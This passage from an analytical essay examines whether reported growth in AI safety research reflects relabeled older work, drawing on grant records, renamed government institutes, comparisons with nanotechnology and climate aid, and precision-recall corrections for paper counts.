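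Not all of the later project is old work. *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild* (Li and Zhu, 2025), a set of slides for a meeting of grant winners, begins with the familiar problem. A model trained on driving scenes labels an unknown object a billboard, with 95 percent confidence, and predicts that it is safe to drive on. The slides then turn to language models that also accept pictures, which make mistakes of their own on unfamiliar data. One of the project's three parts is about such models. A single grant can therefore combine a continuing line of work with some redirection.

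Other funders have filed Li's research under stronger labels. In her profile on the Future of Life Institute's website, *Sharon Li*, she lists out-of-distribution uncertainty first among her interests relevant to "AI existential safety". Schmidt Sciences' *Sharon Li* places similar research in a program called AI Safety Science. The label seems to depend a good deal on the funder, though one can argue that very powerful systems also ought to notice when they face something they weren't trained to handle. Li's case shows that labels can vary this way, but it can't establish how often they do, because she is one researcher and her records are unusually complete.

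Two other projects apply established engineering to systems that learn. Naira Hovakimyan of the University of Illinois is building a system that hands control from a high-performing learned component to a more trustworthy one when necessary. Tucker, writing for the university, says the project extends Hovakimyan's earlier work on adaptive control, and that Hovakimyan plans to test the system on electric cars and small drones by the third year. At the University of Pennsylvania, Nikolai Matni and George Pappas want a four-legged robot to cope with rough ground on search-and-rescue missions. If it slips on a patch of oil, the robot should recognize that something unexpected has happened, and the researchers will use the data to train the next version. Mallon (2023) opens the university's publicity for this project, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, with ChatGPT,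 Google's Bard and plagiarism, but Matni's own explanation is all about robots.

Neither project needed a new name, because engineers who build aircraft and robots have long called this kind of work safety. The abstract of another award, Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, uses the word for avoiding collisions with cars, bicycles and pedestrians. The program's exact vocabulary also predates the call. NSF had paid for research behind *Safety-Assured Design and Adaptation of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 conference paper, and CPS-VO's *2022 NSF SafeTAI Workshop* (2022) records a two-day meeting on safety and trust in AI two months before ChatGPT's release. In this area, the funder seems to have adopted the researchers' word rather than the other way round.

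People involved in the program knew that what they called "safety" differed from what machine learning researchers meant by the word. ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, the web page for a February 2025 meeting, lists broadening the program toward AI safety "studied in AI/ML community" as a purpose of the event. Twenty-one grant winners gave short talks there. Two or three of the talks had titles about generative models or editing what a model knows, and two were about learning human goals or norms. Rajeev Alur organized the meeting, and the report on it, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), says that most of the winners came from control theory, formal methods or the study of computer-controlled physical systems.

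The participants could not agree on one concise definition of safety. Their examples ranged from a drone that must not hit the ceiling to a chatbot that must not make things up. They also had a working group on attacks and defenses for language models, a topic the original call would have excluded. So the program's scope was moving toward newer problems while its label stayed the same.

The report also argues that because companies find it hard to profit from safety, it is a worthwhile subject for academic research with government funding. That may well be true, but the argument comes from academics who would receive the funding and who had just described a very wide range of work as safety.

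### What researchers say about their reasons

There is little direct evidence on why researchers adopted the label. Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, come closest to a study of the incentives. They examined online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that these hold together a community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They also describe the field's funding in 2022, which came chiefly from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose Future Fund dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt that year.

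Ahmed and colleagues set out to explain how people committed to reducing existential risk from AI sustain their community. Their study can explain why the "AI safety" label was available and well funded, but not why a robustness researcher outside that community, who has never read its forums, would add the label to an abstract in 2024. She might have done it for money, out of conviction or because a reviewer suggested it.

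David Krueger, a founding research director of the British AI Safety Institute, has written two recollections that complicate the prestige explanation. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he recalls that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to gain legitimacy, because it also covered more widely accepted problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Some of them later promoted the narrower term "AI existential safety" to undo the dilution that had once seemed useful.

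Krueger's *Diary of a Doomer* gives two further reasons, other than grants, for the interest in alignment. From about 2020, language models had abilities that only specialists could draw out, so methods for making models follow instructions became commercially valuable. Then, starting in 2021, established professors began telling Krueger they were seriously worried about human extinction. He also remembers students who wanted to work on alignment while their professors called it a waste of time, which suggests that the subject had little prestige at first. These are the memories of one participant, who initiated the 2023 statement on extinction and had reason to notice converts. Even so, they include plausible motives other than funding, so a rise in safety papers after a rise in funding does not prove that the funding caused the relabeling.

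Some researchers openly mention money as an advantage of a broad label. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh expect their broad framing to involve more people, which could increase funding and support. This is advice about how to describe a field, not evidence that they or anyone else chose a label to win a particular grant.

Physicists have discussed their motives more directly. In five online groups held for *Hype in Science Communication* (Soto-Sanfiel, Chong and Latorre, 2023), 24 quantum physicists at institutions in the United Arab Emirates talked about hype. Most agreed that scientists exaggerate, and most linked this to competition for funding. One said of joining a wave of hype that "this is a good way to get funding", and added that most researchers then use the money for good science. Participants also blamed large companies and their own institutions' marketing departments. They mostly disliked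 hype but excused their part in it by blaming the academic system.

The argument about AI safety lacks testimony of this kind, which would only partly settle the question of motive. The physicists were volunteers found through the researchers' personal contacts, and they were talking about exaggeration, which can occur without any change of name. A person who admits to being motivated by funding may also have had other reasons. Concealment would be a bigger problem in AI, because few people would tell an interviewer that they had labeled their work as safety research only to get a grant.

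A comparison of NSF's winners with its unsuccessful applicants would be more informative. If both groups' abstracts mentioned safety more often after 2023, the whole field's wording was changing. If only the winners' abstracts changed, and their experiments didn't, the grant would be the more likely cause. Such a study would need the names of unsuccessful applicants, which NSF keeps confidential. The conference tracker provides indirect evidence. Most of the papers behind the recent growth had no visible connection to a listed safety organization or funder, so most of the researchers probably weren't relying on safety grants from those sources, although some may have hoped to get them.

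### Institutes and conference tracks under new names

Governments have also applied the AI safety label to existing organizations. In 2022 Singapore opened a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, with S$50 million for research on trust in digital systems, including ways for organizations to share data without exposing it. In May 2024 the government designated the center the country's AI Safety Institute. An analyst who dates the institute from 2024 would count the older center's staff as new to AI safety that year.

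The designation brought the institute new duties. It represents Singapore among the national safety institutes, and its program covers testing AI models, designing them safely, checking the origin of digital content, and governance. Research on sharing data privately is relabeled work if it continued unchanged and now appears under AI safety. Joint tests of language models with other governments are new. The official title covers both, so telling them apart would require a list of projects with dates.

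The conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) changed its wording in a similar way. It had a special track on "Safe and Robust AI" in 2023, widened the name to "Safe, Robust and Responsible AI" in 2024, and held a track on "AI Alignment" in 2025. These names indicate what the organizers wanted, but they don't show that researchers who had written about verifying neural networks in 2023 turned to human values two years later, because those researchers could submit the same kind of paper to the main program instead. Checking this would require reading what the contributors to the 2023 track published next.

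If the word "safety" attracted organizations while governments favored it, one would expect some to drop it when governments lost interest, as two government institutes did in 2025. In February the British institute became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said its work would not change, but the government's announcement said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team on criminal misuse of AI. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted it to concentrate on demonstrable risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

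Both institutes started with remits that included bias or discrimination as well as severe risks. When they were renamed, their remits dropped or played down bias and discrimination but kept much of the focus on severe risks, so the share of their work on catastrophic risk may have risen even though "safety" was dropped from their names. Krueger attributes the move to "AI security" partly to politics. In his view, the Trump administration and technology companies had tied "AI safety" to "wokeness" to dismiss other concerns, and early efforts to remove racial and gender bias from language models made this easier.

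A search for organizations with "safety" in their names would now miss the British institute and the 75 people McAleese listed there in 2025, including its alignment researchers. A search of grant program names for "safe" would find the project on the four-legged robot but miss AI Forge, which pays for control research. Counts that rely on the label can therefore be too low from 2025 on, and may have been too high before, because political favor affects the label more than it affects the work.

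### Nanotechnology and climate aid

Nanotechnology went through a full cycle of relabeling. Chemists and materials scientists had worked on very small structures for years before the United States announced a national nanotechnology program in 2000 and began to spend heavily on it. In *Field Expansion and Contraction* (2018), the organizational scholar Stine Grodal used interviews, observation and documents to study the field's history from the early 1980s to 2005. She distinguished five communities: futurists, government officials, scientists, entrepreneurs, and firms that sold services to the others.

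Futurists and officials identified most strongly with nanotechnology, and at first they defined it broadly because a larger field attracted more support. Scientists and companies with weaker ties to it then adopted the label and gained access to the field's resources. As the field became crowded, the early communities tried to narrow the definition, and some later arrivals dropped the label when it became less useful to them.

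The early part of Grodal's account resembles the 2021 agenda of Hendrycks and colleagues, who openly hoped to draw established fields toward existential risk. The later tightening resembles the attempts to promote "existential safety." But Grodal's method is suited to studying how a label spreads, and it does not measure what share of nanotechnology papers were older chemistry under a new name. Nanotechnology also had a physical criterion, usually a size below 100 nanometers, that an outsider could check. Whether a study of a language model's inner workings counts as AI safety often depends on its purpose, which is harder to verify.

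Researchers on climate aid have come closer to measuring an error rate. Rich countries report their aid projects to the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy states, and mark whether dealing with climate change is each project's principal aim, a significant aim or not an aim. They have a motive to mark generously, since they have promised large sums for climate projects. In *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?* (2011), Katharina and Axel Michaelowa compared donors' marks with their own reading of the descriptions of projects from 1995 to 2007 and found the marks unreliable.

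Michaelowa and Michaelowa then asked whether the errors were due to carelessness. Careless officials should make about as many mistakes in a country where voters care about the environment as in one where they don't. They found that politics in the donor countries helped to explain the errors, which points to embellishment. Research on AI safety has no equivalent of this second step, which would check whether doubtful safety labels are more common where they bring greater rewards, for instance in applications to safety programs rather than general ones.

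*Climate Adaptation Finance: Fact or Fiction?* (2021), a later and closer check by the aid charity CARE, examined 112 projects in six countries that donors had reported as helping people adapt to climate change. The projects were worth $6.2 billion in total, and CARE concluded that donors had overstated the adaptation money by $2.6 billion, or 42 percent. The projects were not a random sample of all climate aid, and CARE campaigns for more spending on adaptation, so other reviewers might have been more lenient. The 42 percent is also a share of money, which a few expensive projects can dominate, so it is a poor guide to the share of projects that were marked wrongly.

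There is no good reason to expect the same percentage in AI safety. Donor countries mark their projects under written rules and can use the total to show that they have kept a promise, whereas machine learning researchers follow no such rules when they write "safety" in an abstract and may gain nothing from the word. Reviewers of aid can also check whether a bridge was built to withstand floods. For a paper on robustness, they would have to judge whether a method tested on road signs will one day help control a far more capable system, and two competent reviewers could reasonably disagree about that.

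## Correcting growth estimates for relabeling

CARE's reviewers could correct a total for climate aid because they had read about the projects behind it. Correcting a growth rate requires a similar review for both the start and the end of the period, because an error of the same proportion in both years does not change the rate.

### The formula

Suppose that in some year an analyst counts L papers labeled AI safety. The label may come from the papers' authors, a keyword search or a classifier. Precision, p, is the share of these papers that meet a strict criterion, such as aiming mainly to prevent catastrophic harm, so L × p labeled papers meet it. Recall, r, is the share of all papers meeting the criterion that carry the label. If C is the true number of such papers, then C × r of them carry the label. Both products count the same papers, so

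L × p = C × r, and therefore C = L × p / r

Writing 0 for the early year and 1 for the late one, true growth is

C₁/C₀ = (L₁/L₀) × (p₁/p₀) × (r₀/r₁)

For example, a search finds 200 labeled papers in the early year. Of these, 100 meet the criterion, and the search misses another 100 that meet it but lack the label, so p = 0.5, r = 0.5 and C = 200. In the late year the search finds 1,000 labeled papers, of which 400 meet the criterion, and again misses 100, so p = 0.4, r = 0.8 and C = 500. The labeled count grew fivefold, but the number of papers meeting the criterion grew by a factor of 5 × (0.4/0.5) × (0.5/0.8) = 2.5.

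Relabeling can lower precision when groups like the road-sign researchers adopt the label without changing their work, and it can raise recall when people who already worked on catastrophic risk under another name start calling that work AI safety. The analyst wants to count the work on catastrophic risk, but it isn't new, so including it also inflates the growth estimate.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

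A definition that is too broad by a constant factor overstates the number of papers but not their growth rate. Silva and Oduro classified as safety only 27.3 percent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had counted as safety. Suppose that rate held every year and the broad count missed nothing. A rise from 1,000 to 3,000 broad papers would then mean a rise from 273 to 819 strict papers. The broad count would be 3.7 times too high in both years, but both counts would triple. A broad definition therefore exaggerates growth only if its precision falls or its recall rises over time.

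The 27.3 percent can't show whether either happened, because it pools papers from all the years. Silva and Oduro's hand checks have the same limitation. A single precision figure for 2020–2025 can correct the total for those years but not the growth rate, because it multiplies both the starting and ending counts and cancels out.

Precision is also unlikely to stay constant as strict papers become more common, even if the classifier doesn't change. Suppose a classifier finds 90 percent of strict papers and wrongly accepts 5 percent of all others, and that 10,000 papers are published each year. If 100 papers are strict in the early year, it accepts 90 of them and 495 others, for a total of 585. If 600 are strict in the late year, it accepts 540 of them and 470 others, for a total of 1,010. Its precision rises from 15 to 53 percent, and its count grows 1.7-fold while the real number of strict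 papers grows sixfold. When a subject starts out rare and then spreads, an imperfect classifier tends to understate its growth.

The error rate from Roytburg and Miller's validation set can't be applied to a whole conference. In their test, the safety keywords matched 41.3 percent of the papers they should have rejected. At that rate, more than 6,000 of the 15,407 NeurIPS papers would have passed the filter, but only 1,970 did, even though matching an ethics keyword was also enough to pass. Perhaps the test counted ethics papers, which share much of the vocabulary, among those to reject.

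Some search methods have higher recall for recent papers than for early ones. *I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers. The database's maker started from about 350 known papers, collected some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had the language model Claude pick out those it was confident were about AI safety. A paper from 2020 could cite only those of the 350 that already existed, so early papers would be less likely to meet the three-citation requirement. The maker says that papers from 2020 and 2021 are especially likely to be missing. The database may be a good place to look for papers, but its yearly totals would exaggerate growth.

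### Papers tied to safety organizations

In the tracker of three machine learning conferences, safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, a 111-fold increase. Total accepted papers grew 4.4-fold, from 2,701 to 11,979, so safety's share rose 25-fold.

The 2026 figures don't include NeurIPS, the largest of the three conferences. If NeurIPS accepts as many papers as it did in 2025, and the same share of them are about safety as at the other two, the total number of safety papers will be about 1,440, a 160-fold increase. Safety papers' share of all papers would still be up 25-fold, so the share is the better measure for an incomplete year.

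Papers with a connection to a listed safety organization or funder rose from 5 to at least 150. If that connection is the strict criterion, precision fell from 56 to 16 percent, and the formula gives growth of 111 × (0.157/0.556), or about 31-fold. These papers grew about sevenfold as a share of all accepted papers.

This is a correction only if a connection to a listed organization is a good sign of catastrophic-risk work, and it is a weak sign. One coauthor from Google DeepMind is enough for a connection, while a professor who studies deceptive models on an ordinary university grant has none. The list also dates from 2026, so it includes organizations that didn't exist in 2019. Someone who wrote about reward hacking at a university in 2019 and joined a new institute in 2024 would move from the unconnected group to the connected one without changing subject.

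The makers' figures are also hard to reconcile. They found about 600 connected papers across all years. Subtracting the 5 from 2019 and the 150 from 2026 leaves about 445 for 2020–2025, which is a third of the 1,320 safety papers from those years and twice the 2026 share. But the makers say the connected share has shrunk only slightly, so they may have used a stricter test to count the 150 than the 600. If a third of the 2026 safety papers were connected, there would be about 320 connected papers that year, and the increase since 2019 would be 64-fold instead of 30-fold.

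Chance also matters when the base is this small. If reviewers had rejected one of the five connected papers in 2019, the increase would have been 37-fold instead of 30-fold. A count of five is statistically compatible with an underlying average of 1.6 to 11.7 papers a year (a 95 percent interval for rare independent events), so the rise to 150 could be anywhere from 13-fold to 93-fold. Pooling years gives a more stable estimate. The average number of safety papers in the tracker rose from 28.5 a year in 2019–2022 to 405 a year in 2023–2025, a 14-fold increase.

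None of these figures accounts for the tracker's recall, which was very low in 2019. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a list of research on the safety of "transformative AI" (AI powerful enough to change society profoundly), includes 92 technical papers from that year in traditional formats such as manuscripts and journal articles. Even if all nine of the tracker's papers met the database's criteria, they would be about a tenth of that total. If the tracker's recall had since risen to 30 percent because researchers now send more of this work to big conferences, the 111-fold increase would shrink to 37-fold before any correction for precision.

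### Broad and narrow papers over the same years

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), gives a broad count for the years in which the narrow counts rose sharply. The count comes from searching six conferences, including all three of the tracker's, for keywords related to "responsible AI", which covers privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety.

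| Count | 2023 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, all responsible AI | 992 | 1,521 | 1.5-fold |
| Stanford HAI, security and safety only | 276 | 641 | 2.3-fold |
| Silva and Oduro, narrow safety | 160 | 1,282 | 8.0-fold |
| Conference tracker, narrow safety | 101 | 744 | 7.4-fold |

The contrast is larger over 2020–2025. Responsible AI papers tripled, from 489 to 1,521, while narrow safety papers rose 29-fold in the tracker and 38-fold in Silva and Oduro's data. If the growth had come mainly from older fields moving into a broad category, the broad count should have grown at least as fast as the narrow ones.

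Part of the contrast is an artifact of the keyword search, which probably missed a larger share of relevant papers in 2025, when many abstracts used newer terms. If the responsible AI total included every paper that the tracker found, the rest of that total would have shrunk from 891 papers in 2023 to 777 in 2025. That is hard to believe, since Silva and Oduro found that ethics papers kept pace with growing conferences. Missing a larger share of papers in the later year makes growth look too slow, so responsible AI probably grew more than 1.5-fold. It would have to have grown about five times as much to match the narrow counts.

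ETO's data cover an earlier period and a far larger literature. According to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, AI research as a whole grew by 121 percent between 2017 and 2022, and broadly defined safety research grew by 315 percent. Safety's share of AI research therefore rose by about 88 percent (4.15 / 2.21). Safety also grew faster than computer vision (121 percent), language processing (104 percent) and robotics (54 percent). Nearly all of these articles came out before ChatGPT, so relabeling after its release can't account for the increase.

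### Fifteen times the papers, twice the staff

Narrow safety papers in the tracker rose 15.5-fold, from 48 in 2022 to 744 in 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field's technical staff only doubled over the same period, from 300 to 600 full-time equivalents. Output therefore rose from about one conference paper for every six staff members to more than one per staff member. The table shows how large each possible cause would have to be to explain the whole difference between paper growth and staff growth by itself.

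| Possible cause | Change needed | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the conferences | 7.75 times as many accepted papers | 2.45 times as many |
| More papers per person | 7.75 times as many | No direct measure |
| Relabeling | Precision falls to 13% of its 2022 level | No yearly measure |
| Missed staff | The headcount's recall falls to 13% of its 2022 level | Known gaps of unknown size |
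| Redirection by people outside the headcount | About 650 of the 744 papers | Most recent papers have no listed connection |

Conference growth is the easiest cause to correct for. At the 2022 publication rate, 600 staff would have produced 96 papers in 2025. If that rate had grown in proportion to the number of papers the conferences accept, they would have produced about 235. Other causes would then account for about 510 papers, or 68 percent of the total. This is close to the two-thirds of the tracker's 2020–2025 papers that seem to have had no connection to a listed organization or funder. The match may be partly coincidence, since staff do not necessarily get a fixed share of the extra places.

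Higher output per person probably explains some of the remainder, perhaps because research that once appeared on forums now goes to conferences, but it seems unlikely that staff are publishing eight times as much as they did three years earlier. The choice of which formats to count can even reverse a trend. In the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, traditional technical papers from safety organizations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, but with blog posts included, the total rose from 125 to 161. The compilers warn that posts are usually smaller pieces of work than papers and that they collected posts haphazardly.

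Relabeling can't explain most of the gap unless it was extremely widespread. If half of the 510 remaining papers were older work with a rewritten abstract, removing them would leave about 490 papers in 2025, ten times the 2022 figure and still far ahead of the headcount. The tracker also puts robustness work on narrow vision models in a separate class, so the 744 papers exclude the work that would be easiest to relabel. The most likely remaining candidates are papers on language models whose authors mention safety more prominently than they once would have.

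The people missing from the headcount are largely the same people who redirected their work to safety. A professor who switches from image classifiers to jailbreaks adds several papers to the tracker but doesn't appear in a list of safety organizations. One reader of the headcount thought that it omitted dozens of organizations doing at least some safety work, and McAleese replied that he had never come across the ones the reader named. Such omissions make the headcount understate growth only if the share it misses has grown. If the list had included half the field in both years, staff would still have doubled. But if academic work has grown faster than new organizations, as McAleese suspects, his headcount now covers a smaller share of the field.

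Many of these outsiders spend little of their time on safety. Of the 20,690 authors in Roytburg and Miller's collection of safety and ethics papers, 78 percent had only one paper in it over six years. If each of the 510 remaining papers had four authors who spent two months apiece on it, they would have contributed 340 full-time equivalents, more than half the technical headcount. Adding them would bring the 2025 total to 940, about three times the 300 counted in 2022. This overstates the growth, because outsiders also wrote some papers in 2022 and that year's count omits them. Effort may therefore have grown well over twofold, but far less than 15-fold.

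Conference growth and redirection, along with the move from forums to conferences, seem to account for most of the difference. Relabeling probably contributed, but these totals are about as consistent with a sizable amount of it as with a small amount, so narrowing this down requires reading the papers.

### A procedure for counting

An analyst should first write down one definition and apply it to every year with the same software. If the classifier is updated or the keyword list grows, the earlier years should be recounted too. Large jumps, such as those in Stanford HAI's breakdown by country, should prompt a check. Papers credited to the United States fell from 788 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while those credited to China rose from 322 to 812. Stanford HAI considers the reversal consistent with China's lead in AI publications, but a change in how the compilers assigned papers to countries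 would also produce it. Silva and Oduro ran their language models at a setting that allows some randomness, so it would also help to run the classifier twice and count the labels that change.

The next step is to check each year separately by hand. IAPS, a policy research institute, used hand checks in its study *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. Its researchers had GPT-4o suggest a category for each paper, then reviewed the suggestions and changed some of them. Readers later questioned some categories, which bears on precision, and named papers that the study had missed, which bears on recall.

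For the tracker, two people could read all 48 safety papers from 2022 and a random 100 of the 744 from 2025. Many papers will have mixed aims. A study of jailbreaks might devote half its tests to weapons and half to insults, and could reasonably count as half a paper. Suppose the readers sort the papers like this:

| | 2022 (all 48) | 2025 (sample of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly about catastrophic risk | 24 | 30 |
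| Mixed aims | 12 | 40 |
| Not about catastrophic risk | 12 | 30 |

Scaling the sample up to 744 papers gives three estimates of growth:

| How mixed papers count | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 24 | 223 | 9.3-fold |
| As half a paper | 30 | 372 | 12.4-fold |
| As a full paper | 36 | 521 | 14.5-fold |

Sampling error widens the range. With a sample of 100 papers, the true share behind the 30 percent in the top row for 2025 could be anywhere from about 21 to 39 percent, which alone puts the lowest estimate between 6.5-fold and 12-fold. The highest estimate could be as much as 16-fold. In this invented example, a fair summary would be that catastrophic-risk papers at these conferences grew between 6-fold and 16-fold, with a central estimate of 12-fold. Reporting only the 15.5-fold rise in labeled papers would give a figure near the top of that range.

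Recall is harder to check because the missed papers are scattered among thousands of others. The tracker left 11,505 papers from 2025 outside its safety class. If a random sample of 300 included three that belonged in the class, the estimate would be 115 missed papers, but the true number could be from about 25 to 330. Sampling more heavily from neighboring classes such as reliability and ethics, where misses are likely, gives a better estimate for the same amount of reading. When Silva and Oduro compared two language models, they drew 100 papers from each of their four classes and weighted the results by class size. But a person read only the papers on which the models disagreed, so any mistake the models shared went unnoticed. A check for relabeling should also include papers on which the models agree.

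An analyst can't tell from a sample of papers alone whether a 2025 paper continues older work, so they also have to follow the same authors over time. Suppose 200 people who published on robustness or fairness in 2020–2022 have a labeled safety paper in 2025. If 70 of them are asking the same question as before and 130 have changed to a new one, about a third of the group relabeled their work and the rest redirected it. That share applies only to people who published before 2023. Doctoral students who began in 2024 need a separate sample, because assuming that none of them relabeled would understate relabeling if their supervisors gave them old projects under new titles.

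Every result should include its denominator. The number of safety papers, safety's share of papers and the time people spend working on safety can grow at different rates. Between 2022 and 2025, they could easily have grown 12-fold, 5-fold and 3-fold, respectively.

### Objections to strict counting

People who built and used the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* argued over whether motive is a good test. To be included, research had to be motivated by the challenge of making transformative AI safe and substantively inform it. In the comments, a researcher who had worked on verification (proving that no small change to an input can fool a network) complained that this test favored well-known safety organizations. The database listed AugMix, a robustness paper by Dan Hendrycks with coauthors from DeepMind. It left out a benchmark of corrupted images that Hendrycks had published the same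 year without DeepMind coauthors, although the benchmark had been cited four times as often.

One of the compilers answered that "motivated" meant the topic was unusually likely to lead to results on the safety of transformative AI, and had nothing to do with an author's altruism. The compiler thought that Hendrycks' robustness papers would have appeared even if nobody had cared about that subject, and preferred dropping DeepMind's similar papers to adding everyone else's. The researcher replied that most of the DeepMind papers in the database would fail that test too.

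The disagreement matters less once the purpose of the count is clear. A funder who wants to know how crowded a problem is should include useful work that would have happened anyway, because it solves part of the problem whatever its author intended. Someone measuring how much new effort people have directed at catastrophic risk should leave that work out. Researchers can record aim and usefulness in separate columns so that each reader can use the relevant one.

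*I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020* conflates researchers' motives with the substance of their work. Its author thinks that most papers in the database are not substantive and that the great majority come from academics who want citations and good jobs, but gives no classified sample to support this. Even if the post is right about careers, an ambitious student can still find a flaw in a filter that a company then has to fix.

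Language models are bad at rating how much a paper bears on catastrophic risk. The tracker's makers wanted to score papers for relevance to existential risk but found that models did it badly, and noted that people sometimes disagree too. Silva and Oduro's weakest label was likewise the one for how central safety was to a paper. Such mistakes can distort growth estimates if their rate changes from year to year. A model that gives too much weight to a sentence about safety will make more mistakes in years when more papers include one.

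The obvious remedy is to have people who know the field read the papers. The compiler who answered the complaint about verification papers admitted to being a layman who could not tell from the abstracts that the papers were notable. Readers should also not see authors, dates or institutions, so that a famous laboratory's name doesn't sway their judgment, although the language models a paper tests will often reveal its year. Two experts each spending 15 minutes on each of the 148 papers in the example would need 74 hours total, about two weeks' work for one person. Where they disagree, the analyst can report both answers as part of the range.

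The remaining objection is that strict counts leave out robustness and moderation work that later proves valuable. The verification researcher wanted the database to include the first papers on adversarial examples, by Szegedy, Goodfellow and their colleagues, because of the research they led to. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to grow a virus may depend on years of work on detecting abusive comments. Silva and Oduro plan to release their labels for reliability papers so readers who want a wider total can include those papers.

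Adding older papers because they turned out well creates its own bias, since research from 2014 has had more than a decade to prove useful while a paper from 2025 has had about a year. The early counts would keep rising as more old work proved useful, so growth would look slower than it was. To count useful work fairly, analysts would need to assess every paper after the same interval, for example by what other researchers had built on it within three years. They could not then complete the count for 2025 until 2028.
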